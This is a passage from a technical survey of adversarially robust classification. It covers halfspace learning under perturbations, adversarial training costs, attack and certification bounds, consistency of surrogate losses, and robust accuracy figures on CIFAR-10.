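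The number of rounds is of order k² times the number of bits needed to write down the data and the solution. The method also works for linear classifiers on computed features of x if the learner has a separation oracle for the features that the adversary can produce. It fails for degree-2 polynomials because the learner lacks such an oracle.

The oracle is close to necessary, because anyone who can efficiently compute the adversarial loss of halfspaces can also build an approximate separation oracle for N(x).

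The realizable assumption can be relaxed slightly. Suppose some halfspace correctly classifies almost every example under all allowed perturbations, but random noise then flips each label with the same probability η < 1/2. An efficient algorithm still achieves adversarial risk η + ε for any ℓp ball.

### Halfspaces in the agnostic setting

If the labels can be wrong in any pattern, the inner maximum for halfspaces is as easy to compute as before, but the outer minimum is intractable. Even without an adversary, finding a classifier that does slightly better than guessing is hard when the best halfspace makes some errors.

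Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore relax the target in two ways. They measure the learner's risk at a smaller budget, 0.9γ, and allow it to be up to 1.1 times the lowest risk of any halfspace at budget γ, plus ε. They also allow other constants. The inputs lie in the unit ball of an ℓp norm with p ≥ 2, and the halfspaces pass through the origin.

Their algorithm uses an online learner, which updates its halfspace after each mistake. This learner makes at most M mistakes at budget 0.9γ if some halfspace handles everything it sees at budget γ. The algorithm guesses which training examples to show it:

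1. Start with an empty list of examples, and let w be the online learner's first halfspace.
2. Find the training examples on which w fails at budget 0.9γ. If there are none, return w.
3. Otherwise, toss a coin. On heads, return w. On tails, add a random failed example to the list, update w and go back to step 2, up to M + 1 times in all.

As long as the sample risk of w is more than 1.1 times the lowest possible, the best halfspace succeeds on at least 1 in 11 of the examples on which w fails. Each round therefore continues with such an example with probability at least 1/22. A run cannot use M + 1 such examples, because the online learner would then exceed its mistake bound, so a run that always guesses well ends with a halfspace whose sample risk is at most 1.1 times the lowest possible. The probability of such a run is at least about 22^(−M−1). The algorithm repeats the procedure often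 enough to expect one such run and keeps the halfspace with the fewest failures.

For fixed p, M is of order 1/γ², and the running time is 2^(O(1/γ²)) times a polynomial in k/ε. For a per-coordinate budget, M is larger by a factor of log k, and the running time is k^(O(1/γ²)) times a polynomial in 1/ε. At γ = 0.1, 1/γ² is 100, so the second running-time bound is of no practical use for scans with 10,000 pixels.

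A faster learner that returns a halfspace probably does not exist. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, for a per-coordinate budget and a small enough reduction in the learner's budget, no such learner can get within a factor of 1.5 in time f(1/γ)·k^(o(1/γ²)) times a polynomial in 1/ε, for any function f. Their proof assumes the randomised Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly that even approximating the satisfiability of logical formulas takes exponential time. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) had already given nearly matching upper and lower bounds for Euclidean balls.

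### Adversarial training

Neural networks have no simple formula for the inner maximum and no linear program for the outer minimum. Adversarial training approximates both. The network computes a score f(x), and the classifier answers +1 when the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The learner replaces the 0-1 loss by a surrogate loss φ(c·f(y)), where φ is continuous and never increases as its argument grows. Common choices are the hinge loss φ(t) = max(1 − t, 0) and the logistic loss φ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)). Adversarial training tries to minimise the sample version of the adversarial surrogate risk

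L_φ(f, R) = E[ max over y in N(x) of φ(c·f(y)) ].

In each training step, the learner alters a small batch of training examples with a multi-step attack, then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs.

An attack with ten moves needs ten extra passes through the network, so a training step takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. Some methods save time by making only one move, but the network may then resist only that weak attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the two approaches on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. At a budget of 8/255 per pixel, a one-move method called N-FGSM reached 22.7% accuracy under a strong attack, and ten-move training reached 23.8%. At 32/255, the accuracies were 0% and 4.1%.

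### Attacks and certificates

An attack that stops early can also make the measured risk too low. The adversarial risk is the supremum over all the adversary's strategies, and an attack is only one of them. The share of tested examples on which it succeeds is therefore a lower bound on the adversarial risk over the tested set. An unsuccessful attack does not prove that N(x) contains no mislabelled input.

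Combining attacks tightens the bound. If one attack fools the classifier on examples 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools it on examples 21 to 40, the adversarial risk on those 100 examples is at least 40%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) combines the results for the unaltered input and four attacks in this way. It also uses AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that it describes as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. Hanneke and Shaeiri point out that stronger attacks, or attacks adapted to the defence, later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

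A certified method instead gives an upper bound on the adversarial risk. It proves for some examples that h gives the right label throughout N(x), and the share of examples without such a proof is the bound. If an attack fools h on 300 of 1,000 test images and a certifier certifies 550 others, the adversarial risk on the 1,000 images is between 30% and 45%.

Certifiers can miss robust examples because they usually simplify the network. Suppose N(x) is the interval from −1 to 1, and two units both output y for every input y in that interval. The score is the first output minus the second plus 0.5, so it is always 0.5 and the label is always +1. But a certifier that tracks only the range of each unit uses only the fact that both outputs lie between −1 and 1, which allows any score from −1.5 to 2.5. Because that range includes negative scores, the certifier cannot certify the example. Hanneke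 and Shaeiri add that provable defences have had trouble scaling to sufficiently expressive networks and to large image collections such as ImageNet.

### A surrogate risk that misleads

Even a learner that minimises the surrogate risk exactly might not minimise the adversarial risk. A surrogate loss φ is adversarially consistent for P if, for every sequence of functions whose surrogate risk approaches its infimum, the adversarial risk also approaches its infimum, where both infima are over all measurable functions. Without an adversary, a convex φ is consistent for every P if and only if it has a negative slope at 0, so the hinge and logistic losses are both consistent.

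With an adversary, no convex loss is consistent for every P. In the standard counterexample, both labels have probability 1/2, and the inputs of both classes are uniformly distributed on the same ball of radius γ around the origin, where γ is also the adversary's budget. The input carries no information about the label, so the lowest adversarial risk is 1/2, which a constant classifier attains.

Now let f_n be −1/n at the centre and 1/n everywhere else. From any input in the ball, the adversary can reach the centre, where the classifier predicts −1, or another point, where it predicts +1. The classifier therefore fails on every example, so its adversarial risk is 1 for every n.

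The surrogate risk of f_n is φ(−1/n), because the adversary can always find a nearby input whose score has size 1/n and the wrong sign. As n grows, this risk approaches φ(0). If φ is convex, no function has a lower surrogate risk than φ(0), because even without an adversary, the average loss at an input with score s is (φ(s) + φ(−s))/2, which is at least φ(0). With the hinge loss, f_100 has a surrogate risk of 1.01, close to the minimum of 1, but its adversarial risk is twice the minimum adversarial risk.

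The continuous function (|y| − γ/2)/n, where |y| is the distance from the centre, has the same effect without a jump at the centre. From any input in the ball, the adversary can move to the centre, where the function is negative, or outwards to a point where it is positive. The scores again shrink to zero as n grows.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* attributes this distribution to Meunier and colleagues' *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022), and the proof for the sequence f_n to later work by Frank and Niles-Weed. Meunier and colleagues had concluded that no convex loss of this type can be adversarially consistent.

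*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) proves a related result, that no convex surrogate is calibrated when H contains only linear models. Calibration is a condition on the loss at individual inputs. Where the two labels are about equally likely, a convex loss favours scores close to zero, and an adversary can easily change the sign of such a score.

### Losses that are always consistent

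Frank and Niles-Weed determined exactly which losses avoid this problem. Suppose φ is continuous, never increases, and tends to 0 for large arguments. It is adversarially consistent for every P if and only if

inf over s of (φ(s) + φ(−s))/2 < φ(0).

This means that when both labels are equally likely, some nonzero score must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. The calculation for the counterexample shows that no convex loss can meet this condition. The ramp loss φ(t) = min(1, max(1 − t, 0)) meets it. Its value is 1 at a score of 0, while at a score of 1 it is 0 for one label and 1 for the other, an average of 1/2. In the counterexample, the constant function 1 therefore has a surrogate risk of 1/2 and the functions f_n have a surrogate risk of 1, so minimising the surrogate risk correctly favours the constant. A sigmoid shifted to the right also satisfies the condition.

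These losses are harder to optimise. The ramp loss, for example, is flat wherever the score has the wrong sign, so its gradient there gives no direction for correcting the error.

*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) states that no continuous surrogate loss is consistent without assumptions about the distribution. It studies restricted hypothesis sets, such as generalised linear models and networks with one hidden layer, whereas the condition above applies when the learner can choose any measurable function. It also gives conditions on the distribution under which some losses are consistent for those sets.

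### When the best classifier is unique

Convex losses can still work for many distributions. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every classifier between them is also optimal. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if any two are equivalent in this sense.

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives an example of equivalent optimal classifiers that label some points differently. The label −1 has density 1/5 on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, and the label +1 has density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. At budget 1/8, the classifier that always answers +1 is optimal, with risk 1/10. Relabelling any part of the interval from −1/8 to 1/8 as −1 doesn't change the risk, because no +1 example can reach the interior of that interval and the adversary can still move almost every −1 example to a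 point labelled +1.

In the counterexample, by contrast, both constant classifiers are optimal, but most classifiers between them are not. The two constant classifiers are therefore not equivalent, so the adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique up to degeneracy.

In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), Frank proves that this property decides the matter when P has a density. A convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is adversarially consistent for P if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. For positive budgets, she also gives two equivalent ways to check uniqueness:

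- All adversarial Bayes classifiers have the same probability of failing on a −1 example.
- For some optimal attack, the altered inputs at which both labels are equally likely have total probability zero.

The second test is easy to apply to the two normal distributions with means 2 and −2 and standard deviation 1. At budget 1, the optimal attack moves the means to 1 and −1, and the labels are equally likely only at the input 0, which has probability zero. At budget 2, the attack makes the distributions coincide, so the labels are equally likely everywhere. The hinge and logistic losses are therefore consistent for budgets below 2 but not for budgets of 2 or more.

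For two normal distributions with mean 0 and different standard deviations, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy at every budget. Inputs far enough from 0 are much more likely to come from the wider distribution, even after the adversary moves them, so a constant classifier is never optimal.

The adversarial Bayes classifier may not be unique even when the budget is small. In an example from Frank, the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique, but the adversarial one is not unique up to degeneracy at any positive budget. It is still not known which well-behaved distributions have a unique adversarial Bayes classifier, especially in more than one dimension.

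### How fast the adversarial risk falls

Consistency does not establish how small the surrogate risk must be to achieve a given adversarial risk. Frank's 2025 paper, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives the first bounds on this for the risks most commonly used in adversarial training.

When the lowest adversarial risk is 0, a short argument is enough. If the adversary can fool the classifier on an example, it can reach a score that is zero or has the wrong sign, and the surrogate loss there is at least φ(0). Therefore

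L_P(h, R) ≤ L_φ(f, R) / φ(0),

where h is the classifier that f defines. The lowest surrogate risk is also 0 in this case, so a learner that drives the surrogate risk to 0 does the same to the adversarial risk. For the logistic loss, φ(0) is about 0.69, so a surrogate risk of 0.069 guarantees an adversarial risk of at most 0.1. This works for convex losses and requires no density.

Outside this case, Frank proves that for losses that are always consistent, the excess adversarial risk is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk. Excess risk is the amount above the lowest risk of any measurable function. Without an adversary, the constant can be 1 divided by the gap between the two sides of the consistency condition, which gives a constant of 2 for the ramp loss.

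Convex losses also have a linear bound if, under an optimal attack, the probability of the label +1 differs from 1/2 by at least a fixed amount at almost every altered input. The two normal distributions at budget 1 do not satisfy this condition, because the labels are almost equally likely near 0. For such cases, Frank gives another bound, which depends on the distribution and applies whenever the loss is consistent for that distribution. It is not known whether any of these bounds is the best possible.

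### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The usual test for adversarially trained networks is CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, about 3% of the brightness range. Papers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. An attack can fail to find a nearby input that the network mislabels, so robust accuracy can overstate the network's accuracy against an adversary that always finds one.

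*Auto-ART* (2026) lists a robust accuracy of 70.69%, or a measured adversarial risk of about 29%, for a 2023 network by Wang and co-workers on the public leaderboard RobustBench. It calls this network state of the art, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks it fifth on the same leaderboard, where a larger network by Bartoldson and co-workers is first. The best robust accuracy on the leaderboard is therefore higher than 70.69%.

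The evaluation method affects these figures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's attacks, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 27% to 64% for the robust models in its comparison.

Robustness still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, the robust models labelled 82% to 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best ordinary network reached 99.44%. The robust models were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture. For a Euclidean budget of 0.5, however, some robust models matched or exceeded the accuracy of the ordinary reference network.

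Accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* gives these results under AutoAttack for a fairly small network, trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-move attacks:

| Budget per pixel | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 46.95% |
| 12/255 | 33.30% |
| 16/255 | 22.29% |
| 32/255 | 11.48% |

A constant classifier would score 10%, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so training achieved almost nothing at the largest budget. The computed lower bounds for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes are still 0 at that budget, so conflicts between the sampled images do not explain the failure.

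### Robust overfitting and voting

Part of the remaining error comes from robust overfitting, in which further training lowers the adversarial loss on the training images but raises the adversarial risk on new ones. A learner can detect it by attacking held-out images during training, and limit it by keeping the version of the network that does best on them. Convex losses would still fail even if the learner knew P exactly, so their failure is a separate problem.

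The 2026 theorems suggest voting as a remedy. Cullina and colleagues had already listed several proposals for ensemble defences in 2018. But in September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri still posed it as an open question whether voting would help if each adversarially trained network learned from its own random part of the data.

An experiment would have to attack the vote itself, because an attack on a single network may find an input that fools that network but not the majority, which would make the vote look safer than it is. The vote should also be compared with a single network of the same total size. If a vote of ten networks beat one of them, the gain might come only from having ten times as many parameters. Hanneke and Shaeiri point to a result for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network, in which an ensemble is equivalent to one wider model.
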